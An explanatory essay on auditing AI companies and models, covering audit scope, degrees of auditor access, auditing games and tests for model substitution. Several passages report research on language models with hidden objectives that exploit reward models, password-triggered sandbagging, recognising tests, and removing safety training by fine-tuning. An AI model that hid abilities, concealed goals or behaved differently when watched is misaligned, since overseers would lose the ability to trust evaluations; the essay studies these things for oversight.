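A regulator could put pressure on both. Medical devices already go through testing and certification, and Mökander and colleagues suggest making application audits part of that process. If the chatbot counted as a medical device, the regulator could ask for the list of limitations and keep the product off the market until the insurer had dealt with them. This is probably the most reliable solution, but many products have no such regulator.

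The proposal also doesn't put anyone in charge of all three audits. Mökander and colleagues expect that different organisations may carry them out, because each audit needs different skills. Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to coordinate the specialists and take responsibility for the overall conclusion. The three-level proposal would benefit from a similar role. Without it, even competent auditors could each assume that another had tested how the chatbot handles missing symptoms.

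### Four abstraction errors

An auditor can be wrong about a company even if their findings about the part they examined are correct. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe four common forms.

Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system and treating it as typical. A provider might submit its flagship model while some customers use a cheaper version with weaker safeguards, and employees use an unreleased model that can change the company's own software. The audit of the flagship could be accurate but provide little information about the other two.

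Configuration drift occurs when someone changes the software around a model after the audit. Suppose the insurer's chatbot has a filter that passes possible emergencies to a nurse. Nurses complain about false alarms, so an engineer makes the filter less sensitive. The model is the same, but the audit no longer describes the product. A new search source, a new tool or a rule that sends night-time questions to a different model could also make the audit out of date.

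Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, which Brundage and colleagues call non-compositional safety. The chatbot might collect symptoms accurately and send the conversation to a second program, which condenses it into two lines for the nurse. Both programs pass their tests, but the second leaves out a symptom that the patient mentioned in passing, so the nurse doesn't call an ambulance. Judging the parts separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls may make a model with worrying abilities fairly safe to use.

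The fourth error, boundary mismatch, is judging a company's security by its public product. A provider may check customers' identities, limit their use and watch for abuse, yet keep its model's weights on a server that hundreds of employees can copy from. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model without the product's protections. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two leading AI companies have had intellectual property from their AI research stolen.

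Three well-coordinated audits should catch some of these errors. An application auditor who monitors the chatbot in use may well notice the weaker filter and the missing symptom. Portfolio blindness is harder to avoid, because the governance auditor must get a complete list of the provider's models. All three auditors could miss the unprotected weights, because internal security does not belong to any single level.

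### Three targets or one company

The 2023 paper describes its set of activities as "jointly sufficient" to identify the risks of language models. Brundage and colleagues instead treat the whole company as the most important unit of audit. They want the lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems (including their security), computing hardware, and governance.

Hardware is the clearest addition because its usage records can reveal work that a provider hasn't disclosed. Suppose the records show that a provider's chips were busy throughout March, but its disclosed training runs and products account for only 60% of the work. The rest might be an unannounced model or careless record-keeping, and an auditor would want to know about either. An auditor who started with the provider's list of models would have no reason to notice the gap.

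An auditor who examines the whole company can also better judge how far to trust each piece of evidence. For example, the auditor might learn that the person who wrote a safety report had a bonus that depended on the launch. In Mökander and colleagues' proposal, the governance auditor would look at incentives too, but might work for a different firm from the model auditor who relies on the report.

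However, an auditor could spend a year at the provider without learning that the insurer's customers leave out important symptoms. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude companies that only deploy other firms' models, and say that high-risk uses need separate checks suited to the sector and the product. The three-level proposal handles such uses better because it includes an audit of the chatbot and its effects on patients.

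Even the company-wide audit has gaps. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) describes the audit's scope, at all but the lowest level of assurance, as the broadest in the existing literature, but adds that nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand their systems. A company could have complete records and clear responsibilities while its staff no longer understood research that AI had done for them.

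The two proposals use different units of audit but are less opposed than that suggests, and Brundage and colleagues list the three-level approach among the work they build on. The 2023 claim that the three audits are sufficient now looks too strong, since hidden training runs and stolen weights can fall outside all of them. The best response would be to extend the governance audit to hardware and internal security and keep the separate audits of applications. This would cost more, and few auditors could do all of it alone.

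### When the provider also makes the application

Many providers build products on their own models. If the provider in the example launched its own medical chatbot, its application team could read the full list of limitations and its model team could see the output logs, because no contract or nondisclosure agreement would restrict what the two teams share.

But this arrangement removes a useful check. An insurer that rents a model has a reason to ask about its weaknesses and can switch to another supplier. Inside a single company, the managers who want to launch the chatbot may also decide which uses of the model to permit. They could widen the permitted uses to suit the product, and the application auditor would then find that the product complied.

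The auditor should check when the provider wrote the rules and whether it changed them shortly before the launch. Keeping the model and application reports separate would also help, even if one firm writes both. A combined report could make it hard to tell whether the company had fixed a weakness in the model or only hidden it with a filter in its own product. The model's other customers need to know this because they don't have that filter.

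### Openly released weights

Publishing a model's weights partly solves the access problem, because auditors can test the model without asking permission, but it also makes findings harder to pass on. Mökander and colleagues note that people continually retrain and re-upload open models, which makes it unclear when and where to require an audit.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family trees of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Modified versions tended to have shorter model cards than their parent models, with more templated and automatically generated text. A warning that the original model rarely asks about missing symptoms could easily be left out of a modified version's card.

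Restrictions on how a model may be used can also get lost when others modify it. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tended to drift from restrictive commercial terms towards more permissive ones. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which measured downloads instead, found that licences with acceptable-use policies were replacing those without restrictions. Both findings can be true, because original providers may be adding rules that the people who modify their models leave out. The original terms may still apply, but a developer who reads only the latest licence would not know about them.

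A developer who downloads a model would usually need to go back one step at most to find the original model's documents. According to *Economies of Open Intelligence*, only 7% of downloads were of models modified more than once. The original documents can't show what a modification changed, so if someone had retrained the model on posts from a health forum, the insurer's auditor would need to repeat the important tests on the new version.

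Even fewer findings return to the provider of an open model, because the insurer can run the model on its own computers and the provider receives no logs unless the insurer sends them. The provider also can't withdraw copies already downloaded. Brundage and colleagues leave open-weight models out of their proposal and say that only part of it applies to them. The application audit therefore has to cover more when the model is open-weight.

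### Why the proposal stops at three levels

The insurer faces no governance audit, because Mökander and colleagues consider the firms that build applications too numerous and scattered for a fourth level. They argue that three levels balance covering enough of a model's life with keeping the work practical. They acknowledge that the scheme depends on responsible people at every level who want good governance or have incentives to provide it.

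The application audit covers part of the gap by checking that the insurer plans to monitor the chatbot after launch and has procedures for reporting failures. But an auditor who looks at one product can miss problems that affect the whole firm. For example, the insurer might run ten chatbots and assign one nurse to review the alerts from all of them. Each product's plan would name a qualified reviewer, and only someone who compared the plans would see that she had more alerts than she could review.

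There are too many firms to audit them all, but that doesn't justify exempting every one. Mökander and colleagues recommend choosing which applications to audit, and regulators could select firms in the same way. A small company with a recipe assistant could remain exempt, while an insurer whose chatbot gives urgent medical advice to millions of people would have to show who reviews its alerts and who can switch it off.

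Some firms that build on other companies' models may already deserve the scrutiny that a provider receives. Brundage and colleagues count a company as a developer if it significantly extends a leading model's capabilities, either by training it further or by adding major features such as tool use. Under that definition, an insurer that only wrote instructions for the chatbot would not qualify. One that retrained a leading model to diagnose patients and let it order prescriptions might qualify, though the exact boundary is hard to draw.

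## What each degree of access lets an auditor find

Suppose a provider claims that its model won't help anyone make a biological weapon. Each degree of access lets an auditor check a different part of that claim.

| Degree of access | What the auditor can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Whether the provider reports having tested for this danger, and with what result | Whether the report is accurate and complete |
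| Black-box | Whether particular requests produce dangerous help | Whether other requests would, and whether the model or a filter refused |
| Grey-box | Whether the model still refuses without its filters, and what it reasons before refusing | Whether retraining would bring out dangerous knowledge |
| White-box | Whether retraining or changing its internal activity brings that knowledge out | What the provider knew, and what other models it has |
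| Organisational | What the provider's own tests found, and who approved the release | How the model behaves, unless the auditor can test it too |

### The case against relying on black-box tests

Casper and colleagues compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or changing its source code. If a provider claims that its model refuses dangerous requests, a single set of dangerous instructions from the model disproves the claim. A hundred refusals are much weaker evidence that the claim is true, because an auditor can try only a small fraction of the possible requests, and the choice of requests affects the result.

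An auditor can't tell from a refusal alone what caused it. It may have come from the model, a filter on the user's request or the product's interface, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. The difference matters because a filter gives no protection once someone has stolen the model's weights. Asking the model why it refused helps little, because language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

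With white-box access, the auditor can search for failures much more efficiently by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the model's output, then repeatedly picking changes that make a dangerous answer more likely. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but approximate methods exist. They often produce strings of apparent gibberish that a human tester would never think to type.

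Attackers can use such methods even on models whose weights are secret. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on an open model and then trying them on the closed ones. A provider that gives auditors only black-box access may therefore be limiting them to weaker methods than its attackers use.

White-box access also allows fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples. Providers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the models may still have the dangerous knowledge, and researchers have almost entirely undone this safety training with a few harmful examples. If an auditor retrains a model competently and it still can't give useful help with a weapon, that is much better evidence for the provider's claim that it lacks this ability than a long list of refusals.

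Auditors can sometimes also find evidence inside a model that it doesn't behave in a particular way. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only look for flattery in its conversations, while a white-box auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't adapting to the user's politics, although the classifier may simply be too weak to detect that information.

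Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, code and data. This can save auditors time, because finding the right settings for fine-tuning can take weeks and the provider already has them. The provider's internal test results also show auditors which dangers nobody has tested for. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that many risks depend as much on the company's controls as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model.

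### Replies from secrecy, security and cost

Companies have long preferred black-box audits. While lobbying on the EU AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a better case for black-box tests, though it treats them only as a minimum. They work on any model, whatever its internal workings, and their results show what the system does in practice. An auditor who finds a troubling pattern in a model's internal activity still has to show that it affects someone. Black-box access is also less likely to expose the provider's technology.

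The risk of leaks is real, but limiting auditors to black-box access doesn't remove it. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of a model, extract training data and train cheaper imitations. Casper and colleagues argue that, with suitable precautions, an auditor needn't be a greater leak risk than an employee. Employees may even pose a greater risk, since competitors regularly try to recruit them. That seems right for the theft of ideas. Copying the weights is a more serious danger, and Casper and colleagues accept that auditors should usually work without being able to copy them.

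Deep access also requires someone to build secure tools, supervise visiting auditors and answer their questions. Casper and colleagues argue that the provider benefits in return, because a white-box auditor can often trace a flaw to its cause. They concede that without a legal requirement, providers still have strong incentives to limit access.

### How much access, and for which question

Goyal and colleagues tested the value of access directly by training small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each auditor's size, how much of a target model it could see and how many queries it could make. The best combination depended on the question.

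One task was to estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. More queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large, while seeing inside the model cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from the outputs alone. An employer resisting a fairness audit therefore can't justify providing only a small sample of results by offering access to the software's internals.

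In another task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. Auditors were scored on the chance that they would find a manipulated answer more suspicious than an honest one, so guessing scores 0.5. Those who saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction scored about 0.5 however many queries they made. Also seeing the model's raw numerical score raised the auditors' result by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers added roughly another 0.11. A developer can easily fake an answer, but it is harder to fake the internal activity that should have led to it.

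The last task was to detect lies told by four large language models. With 3,000 conversations but no access to internal layers, auditors scored 0.90. With only 100 conversations and one internal layer, they scored 0.92, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, they scored 0.98. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate over such trade-offs, so that a company unwilling to reveal internals might offer more data instead. Judging by these scores, the extra data would usually give the auditor most of the performance possible with both.

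These experiments cover only part of what white-box access offers, because the auditors could read internal activity but not retrain the target. The first two tasks also used tiny classifiers with five inputs.

### The search for a hidden objective

A researcher can also test auditors by planting a flaw in a model and asking people to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues did this at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Their model's hidden aim was to get high scores from a reward model, which is software that scores answers during training in place of human raters. They first taught the model about supposed errors in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. It also exploited others that it had been taught about but not trained to exploit, which suggested it had learned a general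 aim as well as specific tricks.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective or how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. They searched the data, attacked the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into patterns people can interpret. The fourth team had only API access and did not find the objective.

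The result supports giving auditors deeper access, but it doesn't show which part of that access mattered. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the documents describing the errors were in the data. One team's failure is also weak evidence that an API is never enough.

### Later games with less encouraging results

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

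The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three honest models for sandbaggers. They then had another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, after which they got two of the five right, the same score as if they had called every model a sandbagger.

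Retraining was still the most useful method. Retraining on a single correct worked example from the test brought out both sandbaggers' full ability. But retraining sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. This may not matter to an auditor who only needs to know how dangerous a model can be, because the higher score is the relevant one, but accusing a provider of building a deceptive model requires more evidence.

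Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the search in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in 56 versions of one open model, and trained the versions not to admit to them. An AI agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 acted as the auditor. It had ten guesses per model, and a run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58%. It removed the chat format, so that the target continued a piece of text, and used another model to write many varied openings. The white-box tools did less well, and one meant to push the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%.

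This does not necessarily contradict Casper and colleagues, because the best tools needed more access than a normal chat account gives, even though Sheshadri and colleagues class them as black-box. The agent was also poor at using the evidence from some tools, and it had neither the training data nor the ability to retrain the target. Still, the experiment suggests that access to a model's internals could be of little help to an auditor who lacked the skill or time to interpret them.

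### Planted flaws and natural ones

Researchers plant flaws so that they can check auditors' findings against a known answer. How they plant a flaw strongly affects how hard it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded in 87% of runs on one group of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The same tool was little better than ordinary chat on models that had learned from example conversations and then had the strongest training against confessing. Nobody knows which group a naturally occurring flaw would resemble.

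Taylor and colleagues think their sandbagging models could be harder to catch than natural ones, because the team trained the behaviour in directly and the models didn't need to plan it in reasoning an auditor could read. They could also be easier to correct, since a model with the goal of hiding its abilities might resist retraining. The games are closer to the case of a provider deliberately building a deceptive model than to natural sandbagging.

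In the lie-detection experiment, success depended heavily on whether the auditors had trained on the kind of lie being tested. With full access and the most data, Goyal and colleagues' auditors averaged 0.99 on the kind they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. More data often lowered the score on other kinds. A tool's score on planted flaws is therefore more useful for ranking tools than for estimating how many natural flaws an audit would catch.

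### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues proposed AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit would know how much confidence it justifies. Each level adds to the access granted at the level below.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with reasoning traces and optional filters; a few internal documents | Standard danger tests, limited attacks, some interviews | Obvious dangers and glaring gaps in safeguards |
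| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, records of computing use, unredacted safety arguments, staff in several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests, checking decisions against policy | Negligence and selective reporting in the areas examined |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine anything | Continuous monitoring, reviewing major decisions as they happen | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
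| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams, with tamper-evident records | Surprise inspections, checks on the chips themselves, rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |

At AAL-1 and AAL-2, the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively lying. An AAL-3 auditor would catch most lies, but a company that had compromised the monitoring equipment could still deceive the auditor. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out material deception, though an entirely new method of evasion might still succeed. Brundage and colleagues have arms-control treaties in mind for this level, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

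In January 2026, they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, but thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. OpenAI's free model use for the six-day Hugging Face investigation was worth about $400,000 on its own, so the lower estimates may be too low.

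The auditing games suggest that even AAL-2 is harder to achieve than it looks. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at that level to investigate sandbagging, but Taylor and colleagues' team could not reliably detect it with access to the models' internals.

Some of what AAL-2 requires has since begun to happen. METR's reviews used unredacted safety arguments, and in November OpenAI agreed to admit four groups of assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives its terms as six weeks on site from early December, with access to raw reasoning traces, at least one unreleased model, selected internal tests and many old transcripts. Transluce's staff can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's.

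Apollo Research, another of the four, has a longer engagement with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for six people to spend four months examining whether models try to subvert their developer's controls during training, testing and internal use. By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI had reduced the scope to "one part of one model's training", and OpenAI had called this a mischaracterisation, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

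On these terms, the pilots fall somewhere between AAL-1 and AAL-2. They are far from AAL-3, under which the auditor could examine any area of concern without the company's agreement.

### Auditors without an invitation

Most researchers will never be invited to test a company's system, and if they test a public product without an invitation, the company can close their accounts or sue. Longpre and colleagues found that leading companies' terms of service prohibited research into most sensitive flaws. For example, a rule against generating instructions for a weapon also applies to someone checking whether the safeguards work.

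Some researchers had already lost their accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Losing an account can disrupt more than one study, because the same account may support the rest of a researcher's work. Longpre et al. report, based on informal discussions with colleagues, that some researchers wait to see what happens to others first, share findings only with close contacts, or pick safer subjects. Published research may therefore contain the least about the flaws that companies most dislike seeing tested, though informal discussions can't show how often this happens.

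AI companies have more control over researchers than most websites do. People can use a search engine without an account and read public posts on social media, but leading AI models require accounts and their answers are private. Researchers also have to pay for queries, which makes large tests difficult without a grant. A provider may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat the work.

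Longpre and colleagues propose two "safe harbours" for public-interest research. A company offering the legal one would promise not to sue people who test its systems in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The technical one would protect those people's accounts from suspension. The company could let trusted universities or nonprofits approve accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal.

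In computer security, the US Department of Justice set a precedent by issuing guidelines against charging people for good-faith research. Criminals could claim to be researchers. Having universities or nonprofits vet applicants reduces that risk, but it also favours people with connections, which is one of Longpre and colleagues' complaints about existing arrangements. More people can use an appeal process, but only after they have lost access.

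*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) added three proposals for reporting flaws: a standard report form, company disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone affected. The shared system matters because an attack that works on one model often works on others, so reporting it to only one provider leaves the rest exposed.

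Companies' responses have been partial. Some run access programmes for outside researchers, but Longpre and colleagues consider these a poor substitute because the company chooses which applicants to accept and underfunds the programmes. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. This protects the company and its users, whereas a safe harbour would protect the person who reports the problem. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still recommended safe harbours, provided that auditors follow established practice and that victims of harm can still hold someone liable.

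### Letting auditors in safely

The simplest way to give an auditor deep access without losing control of the weights is to have the auditor work at the company. The auditor can explore freely and ask the staff questions, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Nuclear inspection works this way, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to do it.

An auditor who works on site gives up some independence. Each member of Transluce's team needs OpenAI's approval and works on devices that OpenAI supplies. A company that can watch an auditor's screen can learn the tests and prepare for them next time. Brundage and colleagues therefore want secure environments in which the company can't observe or influence the testing. On-site work is also hard to reproduce, since other researchers would need a similar invitation.

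Nondisclosure terms are easy to arrange and familiar from financial auditing, but they limit what readers can check. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are among the models the public knows least about. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), citing Reuters, reported that both companies had tried to control what outside auditors published and had defended this as protecting trade secrets.

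Transluce has negotiated to keep editorial control and can say publicly if redactions affected its conclusions. It will also list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know roughly where evidence is missing, though they still can't examine it. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

A company can show its secrets to only part of the audit team, much as merging companies use "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. The other auditors have to trust the few who saw the secrets, so this works best if those few can explain their reasoning without revealing the secrets.

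Controlled computing environments let auditors work remotely. Casper and colleagues describe a research API through which an auditor could retrain a model or examine its internal activity but not copy its weights. The API needs careful design, because certain combinations of internal data would let someone reconstruct the weights. In another version, the auditor develops tests on a mock model, and the company then runs them on the real one. Because the tests are written as code, the audit is easier to repeat, but the auditor has to trust the company to run them properly and can't immediately follow up a surprising result.

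Secure enclaves, which are isolated areas of a chip, could reduce the need for trust. They can run a test while hiding the auditor's questions from the company and the company's weights from the auditor. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only on small systems not in commercial use. Enclaves are also better suited to tests that both sides have agreed on in advance than to open-ended investigations.

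These arrangements don't help if the company refuses to use them. Brundage and colleagues propose that an auditor should draw an adverse inference from such a refusal, as financial auditors do when a client withholds evidence without good reason. If the provider in the weapons example refused to supply a version without filters, the auditor would report that the provider had not shown the model itself to be safe.

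## When the model tested differs from the model in use

An auditor may test a model thoroughly and find that it almost never helps with weapons, yet customers may get worse behaviour. The service they use may run a different model. The provider may have tried many versions and submitted only the one that scored best. Or customers may have the model the auditor tested, but it behaves better when it detects a test. The auditor has to consider each possibility separately, because proof that customers have the tested model doesn't show that it behaves the same way outside tests.

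### Finding out which model is answering

Customers who buy access to a model see only the answers, not which model produced them. The company can save money by running a smaller model than the one it advertises, or by quantising the advertised one, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs less memory. The substitution can also be innocent, as when a company reroutes requests at busy times.

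*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of detecting such changes, mostly on open models that the researchers ran themselves. Asking models to identify themselves worked poorly. They usually named their family and maker, but correctly answered fewer than 5% of direct questions about their size or precision. Benchmark scores also did little to reveal a change, as Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and a quantised version scored 77.8%.

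An auditor with a copy of the advertised model could ask the copy and the service the same questions and compare the answers. But a model's output is usually partly random, so even two runs of one model will differ. Cai and colleagues turned this randomness off for two small models and asked 100 questions. The answers from commercial services still never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

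### Comparing two samples of answers

The auditor therefore needs many answers from each source, and a way to judge whether the differences are larger than chance would produce. Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used one based on the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures the distance between two sources. If both sources run the same model, an answer from one should resemble an answer from the other as closely as it resembles a second answer from its own source. In symbols:

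MMD(P, Q) = E[k(p, p′)] + E[k(q, q′)] − 2E[k(p, q)]

P is the reference model and Q is the service under test. p and p′ are two independent answers from the reference, and q and q′ are two from the service, all to the same prompt. E is the average over many such pairs, and k measures how similar two answers are. Gao and colleagues computed k by counting the positions where both answers had the same token, then averaged the results over all prompts.

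For example, suppose that when prompted for a colour, the reference model returns "blue" 80% of the time and "red" 20%, while the service returns "blue" 60% of the time and "red" 40%. Two answers from the reference match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and two from the service match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. One answer from each source matches with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. The MMD is 0.68 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08. It would be zero if the service returned the colours in the same proportions as the reference.

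In practice the auditor has only samples, and two samples from the same model will differ slightly by chance. To see how large a distance chance can produce, the auditor can mix all the answers together, split them at random into two groups and recalculate the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If the original distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the reference. This rule gives a false alarm for about 5% of services that run exactly the reference model.

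### What these tests can detect

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they had made themselves, using 25 prompts with about ten answers to each. For models they had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text), the median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. A harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, always detected a switch to an unrelated model. It detected a switch between the small and large versions of Llama 3.1 only 75% of the time, although customers have particular reason to worry about being given a smaller model from the same family.

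In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 endpoints, the services through which nine companies sold access to four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. The test had a 1% false-alarm rate, so chance is very unlikely to explain that many failures. Every endpoint from Perplexity failed, and one was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

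A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why, or whether customers got something worse. A company might have quantised the model, added a watermark or made a mistake in its settings. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation between the distance and the difference in accuracy on coding problems. Still, only two of the nine companies had disclosed a change that would affect the answers. Liang co-founded one of those two, Together AI, and all its endpoints passed. But the code and data are public, so others can check the results. The services may have changed since 2024, so the study is now mainly useful as evidence that undisclosed changes happen.

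Cai and colleagues got weaker results with the same test and similar prompts. On smaller models, it detected a quantised version less than 20% of the time. It did better on larger models, but when the quantised version supplied only a fifth of the answers, the test raised an alarm about as often as it would have for an unchanged model. Auditors should therefore measure a test's power on the models they are checking rather than rely on a published figure. Cai and colleagues also warn that differences in how honest companies run a model can cause false alarms.

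*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test designed for both difficulties. It checks for individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model at different temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). On 26 endpoints that honestly served one of two open models, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When another model supplied 10% of the answers, the test had at least a 69% chance of detecting it in 13 of the 16 settings tried. This is good enough to decide which companies to question, but not to accuse one of cheating, because an auditor who checked all 26 honest endpoints might still raise one or two false alarms.

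All of these tests require something to compare the service with. Anyone can download an open model, but only the provider has the weights of a closed one. For a closed model, an auditor could collect answers to a fixed set of prompts during the model audit and later compare them with answers from the public service. This would show that something had changed since the audit, but not what had changed. Gao and colleagues propose a similar comparison over time to detect unannounced updates.

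Token probabilities give a stronger signal than text because they respond to small changes in the weights. But they also vary somewhat with hardware and software, and in March 2025 several companies, including Anthropic, didn't offer them. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare overall patterns of answers from checks that use a shared seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. If the provider shared the seed, an auditor with the weights could in principle check individual answers.

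A provider that could recognise an auditor's queries could answer them differently from everyone else's. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that reduced emissions during laboratory tests, and researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road. Cai and colleagues conclude that no method based on software alone can reliably catch a determined provider.

### Choosing the best of several versions

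A provider can also mislead people by testing many versions of a model and reporting the best score. Chatbot Arena is a public ranking on which users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed data on about two million of these contests and found that a few companies could test many versions privately and choose which score to publish. Meta tested 27 private versions in one month before it released Llama 4. The site also didn't guarantee that the ranked version was the one customers could use.

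Reporting the best score inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Each score depends partly on luck, such as which users voted and what they asked. If the scores follow a normal distribution, then:

average best score = true score + σ × m(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and m(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one draw, about 0.85 for three, 1.54 for ten and 2.0 for 27. If every version has a true score of 1,300 and σ is 10 points, a company that tests one version will score 1,300 on average. With three versions, its best score will average about 1,308, and with 27, 1,320. A competitor that submitted only one version of a better model, with a true score of 1,315, would on average rank below the company that tested 27.

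Meta's versions presumably differed in quality, so testing them may also have helped the company find a better one. To separate real improvement from luck, the site could test the chosen version again with new votes. On average, only the real improvement would remain in the new score.

Companies that test more also receive more of the users' requests, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data. In an experiment, the researchers increased the share of data from the site in a model's training from zero to 70%, and the model's win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model got better at the kind of requests people make on the site, but not necessarily at anything else.

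Singh's team first raised unequal treatment with the site's operators in November 2024, after noticing that the site showed users the team's model less often than large companies' models. The next month, the operators published a policy committing them to showing all models at a consistent rate, but Singh's team reports that the differences continued. The team accepts that companies have good reasons to test unfinished models privately, but wants the site to publish every score and limit the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. Several team members work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking, and they disclose this. The team also acknowledges that the problems may have built up gradually through concessions to large providers.

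The same problem can arise in an audit if a provider runs its safety tests on ten versions of a model and shows the auditor only the best result. This is another reason for the auditor to ask for abandoned tests and to test the version being sold.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. This recognition may appear in the model's answer or reasoning, or only in its internal activity.

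The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended.

Considering that a task might be a test is weaker than being sure that it is. The figure also doesn't show how well the model can tell tests from real use, because that depends on how often it also suspects a test during real use. If it did so in 96% of real tasks too, the suspicion wouldn't help it tell them apart, but if it did so in only 1%, it could tell them apart very well.

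An auditor can conclude less from good behaviour when the model suspects it is being tested. If a model passes 1,000 tests but suspects a test in 960 of them, only 40 show how it behaves without that suspicion. By the rule of three, 1,000 passes would rule out a failure rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but 40 passes would rule out only a rate above 7.5%. Those 40 tests may also be unusual, since something about them kept the model from becoming suspicious.

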